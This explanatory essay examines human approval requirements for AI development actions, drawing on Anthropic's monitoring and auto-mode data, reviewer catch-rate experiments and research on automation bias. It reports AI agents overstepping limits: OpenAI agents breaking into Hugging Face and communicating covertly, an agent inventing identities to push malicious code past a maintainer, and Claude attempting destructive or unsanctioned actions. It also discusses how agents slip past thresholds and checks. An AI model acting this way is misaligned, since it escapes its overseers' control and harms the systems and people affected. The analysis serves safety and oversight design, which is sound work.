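# Human approval requirements for AI development actions as a safety measure

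## What a human approval requirement is and why automated AI research raises the question

A human approval requirement is a rule that a specified action may not go ahead until a person has reviewed and approved it. For example, a bank may require a manager's signature on every large transfer. In AI development, the rule would cover steps in making a new model, such as changing the code that trains it or starting an expensive training run. Work stops at each approval step until a person decides, so requiring approval for every small action would be impractical. The rule therefore also needs a list of consequential actions, meaning those important enough, or hard enough to undo, to need approval.

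For most of the history of AI, there was little reason to write such a rule down because people wrote the code and ran the experiments, and whoever took a step had in effect approved it. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the engineering and research that produce new AI systems, changes that. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human input. No company has reached that point. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said this outcome is avoidable but may come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

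### What approval is not

People use "human oversight" for almost any arrangement that keeps a person in the process, but these arrangements can differ greatly in what happens when that person does nothing. An approval requirement blocks an action until someone approves it, while monitoring with power to intervene lets the action proceed unless someone stops it.

Anthropic uses software to check what its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) are about to do. This real-time monitor blocks or alters an action if it looks dangerous. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed the details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The monitor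 resembles a human approval step because it checks actions before they happen, but the actions it lets through need no person's consent.

Checking a sample afterwards is an even weaker means of prevention. Anthropic also runs software over what its agents have already done. The software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. A reviewer can learn that something went wrong, tighten the rules and perhaps undo the damage, but the action has already happened. Reviewers see the transcripts the software ranks as worst, not a random sample, so they may never learn of a kind of problem it fails to recognise.

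Setting goals at the start is the practice most easily mistaken for approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool Claude Code, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A person who sets a goal exercises control, but does so before knowing what the system will do to reach it, and those actions may be the source of harm.

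A company can set goals for its AI agents at the start and monitor them later, without requiring approval at any point. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a July 2026 post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, on the stages by which organisations adopt AI. In the last stage he describes, hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny wrote that Anthropic was one stage short of this and pushing towards it.

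### Who builds a model now

Developers make a model in roughly five stages. They write code and run experiments, often on small models, to find out which changes help. They then commit computing power to a full training run, use the resulting model inside the company, and release it to the public. The stages overlap, and they form a loop because the model used internally helps write the code for the next one.

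AI has advanced furthest in writing code. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls that multiple "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat high. Engineers still direct and review the work, but human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new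 code.

AI models are also doing more of the work of running experiments, provided that a person has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on how much it can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. That same month Anthropic published a more open-ended trial on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring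 rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. In August 2026, however, Anthropic reported that Claude had found fixes for all ten alignment failures it was given (ways in which a model behaves against its developers' intentions), and that the fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Humans are still better than AI models at choosing what to try next, but it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models what they would have done instead. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. This doesn't show that the models have better judgement overall, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went off course. On 127 others, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions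 only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account of the company's own research. By mid-August, OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Agents were also doing more of the monitoring of training runs. Yet among tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

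People keep the decisions on large training runs and on release. Internal use, which comes between the two, gets less attention and may matter more. Bodkin and colleagues point out that companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that had not yet been released to the public. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A rule that required human approval only at release would not have applied to that incident.

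### The 26% figure, and what came after it

Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's AI research and development. The term comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one level below full autonomy and means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while, in the wording that Bodkin and colleagues quote, a "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". More than 90% of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level or higher, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

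Under that definition, humans still give approval even where AI leads. This is only partly reassuring, because a person who approves outputs sees the end of a long series of actions and may have approved none of them. The definition also describes only current practice. A human approval requirement would oblige Anthropic to continue that practice, but the definition does not.

The figure is rough. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and documents and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude assigned the level, so a model was grading the contribution of models. A lenient grader could inflate the figure, but leniency alone would less easily explain its rise from below 1% in February 2026 to its current value six months later, assuming Anthropic measured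 both months in the same way.

Newer evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This evidence is only partly independent of Anthropic, because METR drew it from the company's internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. The gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers. According to the nonprofit Globaia's summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts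 of model training, though researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life".

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already said that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

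### What the rule is meant to prevent

The simplest kind of harm is a mistake that the researcher in charge does not notice. An agent may misread what its user wanted, leave a job half done, or take a destructive action. Every software company has this problem in some form, and the usual remedy is to have a second person check the work.

AI development adds a way for mistakes to persist, because one model can help build the next. Suppose an agent changes the code that scores a model during training, and the new version rewards programs that pass their tests whether or not they work. The next model learns to write such programs, then helps to build its successor, perhaps including the scoring code. The flaw can carry over even if nobody intended the change. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a flaw which reaches a trained model is expensive to remove, because the company must retrain, and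 that nobody may be able to detect it. Anthropic has the same worry about misaligned behaviour, which is rare in current models but could become more common with each generation that AI builds, while people understand it less and less, until they can no longer control the systems. The case for approval before the action is strongest here, because a flaw found a month later may already be in two generations of models.

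Speed is another concern, because progress could outrun people's ability to follow it even if no single step went wrong. One Anthropic employee described days on which everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly urging the industry to slow down during METR's visit. METR's other report of that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An approval requirement slows development, which could help even if reviewers never caught a bad change, as long as they took real time over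 each decision. This delay is also the requirement's main drawback.

The idea of requiring approval is older than any of these figures. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a consensus statement in Beijing on AI systems that replicate or upgrade themselves. Under the statement, no system should "be able to" do this unless people have explicitly approved it and given their "assistance". "Able to" implies a technical barrier, not just a company policy against it. "Assistance" means that people must take part in the work, not just sign off on it when it is finished. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Good monitoring might meet that standard, but it would not meet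 the stricter one in the Beijing statement.

Bodkin and colleagues want companies to honour the 2024 statement until someone can make a strong documented case that self-improvement without human oversight is safe. They also think approval without understanding is meaningless, which is a serious objection to a rule that requires only approval.

That leaves the questions of whether approval works and whose interest it serves. For approval to work, a person has to recognise the dangerous action among the harmless ones, and keep doing so as the number of requests grows. Those who would do the approving are mostly employees of AI companies. Their own part in the work is shrinking, and their power to bargain for such a rule may shrink with it. Requiring human approval before any model is improved also guarantees paid work for approvers. The demand could therefore be a sound precaution, featherbedding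 (requiring an employer to keep or pay workers it does not need), or some of each.

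## Which actions need approval and how an approval step works

An approval step begins when an agent or an employee proposes an action. A rule determines whether the action needs approval. If it does, a reviewer receives information about the action and makes a decision, which the system enforces and records. A failure at any of these stages can allow a dangerous action, and more careful reviewing would prevent only some of these failures.

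### Schulman's proposal

*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023), a short talk by a co-founder of OpenAI, set out an early version of the rule. Schulman worried that even if developers made the most powerful systems do roughly what people intend, AI would still come to outperform people at nearly every job, and companies run by AI could operate much faster than companies run by people. Owners would then have strong economic reasons to hand over decisions to AI, and armies and governments might do the same.

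Schulman proposed building capable AI systems that limit their own autonomy by asking a person for approval before any consequential action. He called this a leash, but said the word was slightly wrong because the model itself enforces the restriction. The person has to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay", and the AI is responsible for making sure they do. It might have to teach them the background first, then quiz them to check that they understood.

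Someone would still have to define which actions are consequential. Schulman suggested transactions above a certain value and actions that significantly affect a person, such as firing them. He thought developers could start immediately with ordinary AI assistants, which should ask before spending a user's money or giving the user's credentials to another website. This would help against phishing in any case and give developers practice. He considered the idea challenging but feasible with the alignment methods of 2023.

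He also called it "deeply flawed". He expected heavy pressure to remove the limit because it slows things down, and he feared that regulators would use it to keep AI out of people's jobs.

None of Schulman's examples comes from AI development, where consequential actions are harder to spot than the firing of an employee. A harmful change to training data may look like many harmless ones. The proposal also entrusts a lot to the AI it is meant to restrain, which has to decide when to ask for approval and explain its own case.

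### Actions that never reach a reviewer

An approval step covers only the actions that reach it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the company traced the break-in after a security alert, not because any agent had asked a person for permission.

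Under Schulman's rule, those same agents would have been responsible for asking. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards, so a model trained to ask might do better. Still, a model can evidently recognise that an action is out of bounds and take it anyway. A company would be safer if it also had a control outside the model. For example, the computing cluster could block large training runs until a named employee signs off on them.

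Actions can also escape review without any bad intent. An agent may write a script and then ask to run it, and the request then shows only a harmless file name. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, which looks at what the script would do and treats a chain of linked commands as one action. Delegation causes a similar problem. When one agent gives a task to another, the second receives it as though a user had requested it, so Anthropic checks the task before the handover.

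Thresholds have a simpler weakness. If only experiments above a certain cost need approval, an agent can run ten that each cost a tenth as much without approval. It may do so just because small experiments are convenient. The threshold therefore has to apply to their total cost.

### Sorting actions by risk

Claude Code shows how a rule can sort a large number of actions. In its manual mode, the program asks the user before most file edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode, software decides instead. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for subscribers in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It uses three tiers:

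- **Tier 1** covers actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with anything the user has approved in advance. These go ahead without a check.
- **Tier 2** covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also go ahead, because version control (software that keeps earlier copies of the code) lets a person inspect the edits later and undo them.
- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including most commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and the launch of further agents. These go to a check before they run.

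In auto mode, a second AI model does the checking. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. Auto mode is therefore not a human approval requirement, but a company could use the same tiers to decide which actions a person must approve.

Anthropic wrote the check's rules with real incidents in mind. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Both actions were dangerous because they might not have matched what the user asked for. A list of forbidden commands would not handle these cases well, because deleting branches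 and cancelling jobs are normal parts of the work.

Users can undermine the sorting by approving too much in advance. By June 2026, 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had pre-approved every command. Anthropic found that another 43% had pre-approved programs that can run almost any code, which has nearly the same effect. Auto mode ignores these blanket approvals but keeps narrow ones.

A rule can also block one way of doing something while allowing another. By default, the check stops Claude from merging a proposed code change that no person has approved, and from approving its own proposals. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, the check also allows Claude to send code directly to a project's main branch by default, which Anthropic's earlier account listed among the actions to block. Whether a person must approve new code then depends on whether the project's own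 settings forbid direct changes.

### What the reviewer sees and what a "yes" covers

Neely (2026), who advises companies on AI governance, argues in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* that approvers need information that does not come from the agent. Neely describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. A human reviewer caught it, but the institute acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

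Anthropic similarly removes the agent's own explanations from what its automated check reads, because an agent's arguments could lead the check to a bad decision. When Anthropic left in both the explanations and the results of the agent's earlier commands, the check did worse on a set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Without this information, however, the check can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up.

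This complicates Schulman's proposal, in which the AI teaches the reviewer. A reviewer probably does need the agent's explanation to understand unfamiliar research, but someone else should write the quiz, and the reviewer should be able to check the main facts against another source. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives a useful list of what to check in data analysis: which methods the agent used, which files it accessed, and whether someone can reproduce the results. Reviewers can check much of this in system logs and test the rest by repeating the run.

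The reviewer then decides, but their answer may be too vague even if they are paying attention, which becomes harder after many requests in a row. Anthropic studied dangerous actions that its check had let through, and found that in most cases the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as consent. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), which the check counted as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

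Claude Code now interprets approval narrowly. It blocks force-pushes, which can overwrite a branch's history, and telling it "you can force-push" does not lift the block. The user also has to name the branch, and the approval covers one action unless the user says it covers later ones too. Human approvals in AI development need to be just as specific. If a researcher approves a new mix of training data on Monday, that approval shouldn't cover whatever the agent adds to the mix on Tuesday.

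### Making the decision hold

The system also needs a rule for when no decision arrives. Claude Code refuses an action if the server reviewing it returns no verdict. An approval step that let actions through after an hour without a decision would be monitoring with the power to intervene. The action that runs must also be the one the reviewer saw. If another program alters an action after the review, Claude Code can refuse it.

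After a refusal, an agent may look for another way to do the same thing. This is often fine, since the other way may be safer, but an agent that tries twenty variations may find one that passes. Claude Code therefore pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

Limits that a user sets in conversation can be lost by accident. If a user tells Claude to "wait until I review before deploying", the check enforces this by rereading the conversation each time. In a long session, the software shortens the conversation to save space and may drop that message. Anthropic advises users who want a guarantee to put the limit in their settings.

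The approval record should contain the exact action, the person who approved it, and the information they had. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether a reviewer who gave a bad approval was careless or misled. The agent must not be able to edit the record. By default, Claude Code's check blocks Claude from writing to its own session transcripts, switching off logging, or changing its own permissions.

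### Where approval can sit

A company can require approval for a single command or for a decision that comes up a few times a year. The comparison below is based on rough judgement, except for Anthropic's count of agent decisions.

| Level | How often it comes up | Can people undo it? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | More than a billion agent decisions a month at Anthropic | Usually, but some deletions and leaks are permanent | Mostly small, occasionally severe |
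| Code change | Very often | Easily, until a model has trained with it | A hidden fault in the code that trains or tests models |
| Experiment | Often | Mostly, though the computing time is gone | Misleading results, or agents acting outside the test |
| Large training run | Rarely | The company can discard the model but not recover the cost | A flaw built into a major model |
| Internal use of a new model | Rarely | The company can withdraw the model but may have to trace everything it did | Damage to company systems, or a bad influence on the next model |
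| Change to the monitoring system | Fairly rarely | The old settings are easy to restore, but not the missed warnings | Dangerous actions at every other level go unnoticed |

There are too many commands for humans to approve each one. If people spent ten seconds on each of a billion decisions a month, they would need about 2.8 million hours, the full-time work of some 17,000 people. There are fewer code changes than commands, but their number is also growing. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a single class of errors at Anthropic, with one engineer overseeing the work.

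Harm does not rise steadily from one level to the next, though. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs across about two thousand parts of a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The automated check stopped it. These single commands could have done as much damage as a badly planned training run.

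People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, which is less clear for single commands. It doesn't prove that they review plans better, because a plan contains more to disagree with and many of the rejections may concern taste rather than safety.

Some companies already set the level of human approval by what is at stake. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a team at the self-driving company Nuro whose agents run experiments overnight and leave proposed code changes for people to review in the morning. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for other work but checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, so they are better evidence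 of how customers divide work between agents and people than of how safe that division is.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an agenda for AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, because people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. Between those points, people can monitor agents, review actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. If agents prove reliable, the company can relax the approval requirements.

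Relaxing approval requirements makes sense for a stable product that does the same kind of work every day. It is riskier in AI development, because a good record is evidence only about a particular model doing particular tasks, and the purpose of the work is to replace that model with a more capable one. A model might also behave well only while it expects review. The companion report leaves out agents that work as their developers built them but pursue the wrong goals, and it notes that self-improving agents will need an approach that accounts for how they change. A company should therefore make each new model earn its autonomy again, and should not treat reliability in writing code as evidence of reliability in running experiments.

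A workable list of AI development actions that need approval would always include large training runs, the first internal use of a new model, and changes to the monitoring system. These are rare enough for a person to spend hours or days reviewing each one. Experiments would need approval if they are expensive or give agents new access, and code changes would need it if they affect how the company trains, scores or monitors models. Single commands would need approval only if they could destroy or expose something important. The list would still miss some dangerous actions, because whoever writes it has to foresee which kinds of code or experiment matter.

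### A change to a training recipe

Suppose an AI agent proposes a change to a training recipe, meaning the data, tasks and settings a company uses to train a model. Several agents work together in 10% of the current training tasks. The change would raise this share to 20%, which the AI agent predicts will make the next model better at large projects.

If commands are approved one at a time, the reviewer sees a request to replace 0.10 with 0.20 in a settings file. Under Claude Code's tiers, the edit would not reach the check because the file is inside the project folder. The command that starts a test run would probably reach it, but that command shows what will run and very little about why.

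A reviewer of the code change sees the altered line, the agent's explanation and the results of automated tests. They can confirm that the number is right and applies to the intended tasks, but they cannot tell from the code how a model will behave after training on twice as many of those tasks.

Asking the reviewer to approve the experiment is more useful. The plan describes the small model that the agent will train, the comparison it will make and what would count as success. A good reviewer might notice that the agent intends to measure only how many tasks the model completes, and could require another test to see whether agents that should be working alone start contacting one another.

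OpenAI's experience gives a reason to ask for that test. Before the July break-in, some of its agents had found ways to communicate during training when they were not supposed to. OpenAI believes that this habit spread from training tasks in which it allowed agents to cooperate. No reviewer could have seen this in a single command or line of code, and they might have missed it in a small experiment too, because a small model may lack the skill to show the problem.

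By the time of the large training run, the change is one of many. The reviewer sees the budget, the full list of changes and the evidence for each, and has to rely on whoever approved the earlier experiments. The reviewer can still ask whether anyone has tested the changes together, and what result would make the company stop the run partway through. A company can stop or postpone a run even at this level, and OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the break-in.

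Approval for internal use comes after training, when people can test the finished model. The reviewer can check whether its agents respect limits on communication, and can approve the model with restrictions. For example, they might let the model write code in an isolated environment but not launch other agents.

The original change may also lead an agent to propose making the monitoring system less sensitive, for example if the new model's agents send one another many more legitimate messages and these set off false alarms all day. The code change is again one number in a settings file. To judge it, the reviewer needs a list of past actions that the old setting caught and the new one would miss. The agent that proposed the change should not compile this list.

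## How often human reviewers catch dangerous actions

An approval step stops a dangerous action only if the reviewer refuses it. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions shown to reviewers that they block. In 2026, Anthropic measured a very low catch rate among people supervising a coding agent.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about.

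Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check that Claude Code uses in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked a command that the tester had approved in 800 cases, and the tester blocked a command that the check had allowed in six.

There were 137 commands that both the tester and the check blocked, and 110 that both missed. By these counts, requiring the tester's approval as well as the check's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the check alone to 89.6%.

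Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random, so some of the drop could come from differences between testers who had short sessions and those who had long ones. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter shifts would help only a little.

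### Whether AI developers would do better

People may take more care with their own work. The testers had no project of their own at risk and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment mattered. An engineer whose approval might destroy a colleague's training run has more reason to read the command and is more likely to know what it would do.

On the other hand, the test was easier than real reviewing in some ways. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Real agents often overstep while trying to help, and Anthropic notes that such actions look like reasonable problem-solving. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The check stopped it, but a busy reviewer could easily have mistaken it for a sensible workaround. An engineer at an AI company might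 catch 30% or 50% of dangerous actions, but assuming 95% would be unjustified without measuring it.

A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous actions. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused or how many the check would have blocked. But in an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the check blocked only 0.4%, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain its catch rate.

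In the same earlier test, the check did worse on dangerous actions, letting through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic had collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or the problem came to light afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, and those cases may be the hardest for software to catch too.

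Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it built the check and sells the product that contains it. Most subscribers no longer pay for the check's extra computing, but the company still gains when customers let agents run for longer. It reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes.

Even so, Anthropic said in its first account that the checking software was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August 2026 it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A computing cluster that trains new AI models surely counts as high-stakes infrastructure.

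### Approval in everyday use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Many of them may well click without reading, as Anthropic infers from this figure. But the figure doesn't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had switched off permission requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Requiring approval too often can therefore leave a company with less review than requiring it rarely.

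Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was on a ten-point scale. A 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

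These were real projects where mistakes had consequences, which answers one objection to the experiment. But users chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, it would look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety software flags. If it flags many harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share falls even if users are no safer. The experiment is better evidence because the testers and the check reviewed the same commands.

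### How much danger approval leaves

Suppose AI agents propose 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a person reviews each action. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they block 1.4 on average and approve the other 8.6.

Adding reviewers increases the share of dangerous actions caught, but slowly. If each reviewer catches a share *c* of them, the reviewers' errors are independent, and any reviewer can block an action, then *n* reviewers together catch 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ. With *c* at 13.6%, two reviewers catch 25%, five catch 52%, and it takes 16 to reach 90%.

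| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous actions left out of 10 | Independent reviewers needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more requests | 5% | 9.5 | 45 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 8.6 | 16 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 8.3 | 13 |
| Automated check, on real overreaching actions | 83% | 1.7 | 2 |
| Automated check, on the testers' commands | 89% | 1.1 | 2 |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the next reviewer more likely to make the same one. In the experiment, testers blocked 15% of the commands that the automated check also blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the commands the software missed were also harder for people to catch. Two engineers with similar training, looking at the same screen, probably make even more of the same mistakes. The second may also look less closely after seeing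 that a colleague has already approved the command. Two copies of the same automated check would be worse still, since they would make nearly identical mistakes.

A company could use people's time better by running the check first. With the error rates from Anthropic's earlier test, the check would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions, along with about 40 harmless ones. A person could then review only those 48, of which one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand, and spend several minutes on each. The reviewer would identify the false alarms but would never see the two dangerous actions the check missed.

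The check could catch more overreaching actions if it used only the first of its two passes. Anthropic found that this quick pass alone missed 6.6% of them, compared with 17% for both passes together, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. That many false alarms would frustrate someone writing a website, but they might be acceptable for agents working on the code that trains a new model. In the example above, people would have to review about 850 harmless actions to find nine dangerous ones, and fatigue would become a problem again.

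### Automation bias

A reviewer sees an action that an agent has already selected, which makes it easier to approve. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. Approving a dangerous request is close to a commission error, while missing a danger because an automated check raised no alarm is an omission error.

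In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave wrong instructions, and students followed them an average of 3.92 times, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

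Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain this, because the students thought it was right about 81% of the time when it was actually right 94% of the time. Reminding reviewers that AI makes mistakes is therefore probably not enough, since they can believe it and still go along with the AI.

The aid improved overall performance from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. It helped with the events it covered and made people worse at the rest. If the same happens to people who review actions after an automated check, they will mostly agree with the check and stop looking for what it misses. Companies that use both automated checks and human review should test them together, because adding up their separate catch rates would overstate the protection.

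An AI company should put a reviewer's name on every approval for the record, but this may not make reviewers read more closely. Mosier and colleagues studied students and commercial pilots, and in both groups the people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier and colleagues, reports that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance. The pilots who reported feeling accountable again did better, but they may simply have been more careful people.

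### Whether an approval rule can make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight they require. Green argued that the policies can do harm by legitimising flawed algorithms. A government agency can adopt a bad algorithm on the grounds that an official has the final say, and can blame the official when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to submit that case to public review.

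Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that, under American liability law, a company can shift the blame for a design fault onto the person supervising its AI product. Tschider also argues that supervision can't reliably make an unsafe system safe, and that developers would probably design more carefully if they couldn't count on someone to step in. The article proposes moving liability from the supervisor to the people who make the design decisions.

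An AI company whose reviewers catch one dangerous action in seven could easily respond to an accident by producing a thousand signed approvals and blaming the engineer who signed the wrong one. The company might also have given its agents more access than it would have risked without the approval requirement, in which case the requirement would have increased the danger.

One reply is that AI researchers are better placed than the officials Green had in mind, who often rely on systems that someone else built. People who approve a large training run know the technology and can take days to decide. Tschider makes a similar allowance for experts such as pilots and surgeons, whose skills don't come from using AI, though even they may lack the information they need. The reply is good for training runs but poor for single commands, and it gets weaker as researchers learn more of their trade by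 working with AI.

Defenders of approval rules can also argue that blocking 1.4 dangerous actions out of 10 is better than blocking none, provided other precautions stay the same. Green objects that they don't, because the approval rule becomes a reason to relax them.

Companies could settle much of this by planting harmless copies of dangerous requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers, and publishing how many their reviewers catch. Reviewers might also pay more attention if they know that some requests are plants. A company unwilling to run this test shouldn't cite its approval steps as evidence of safety.

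### The case for automated review

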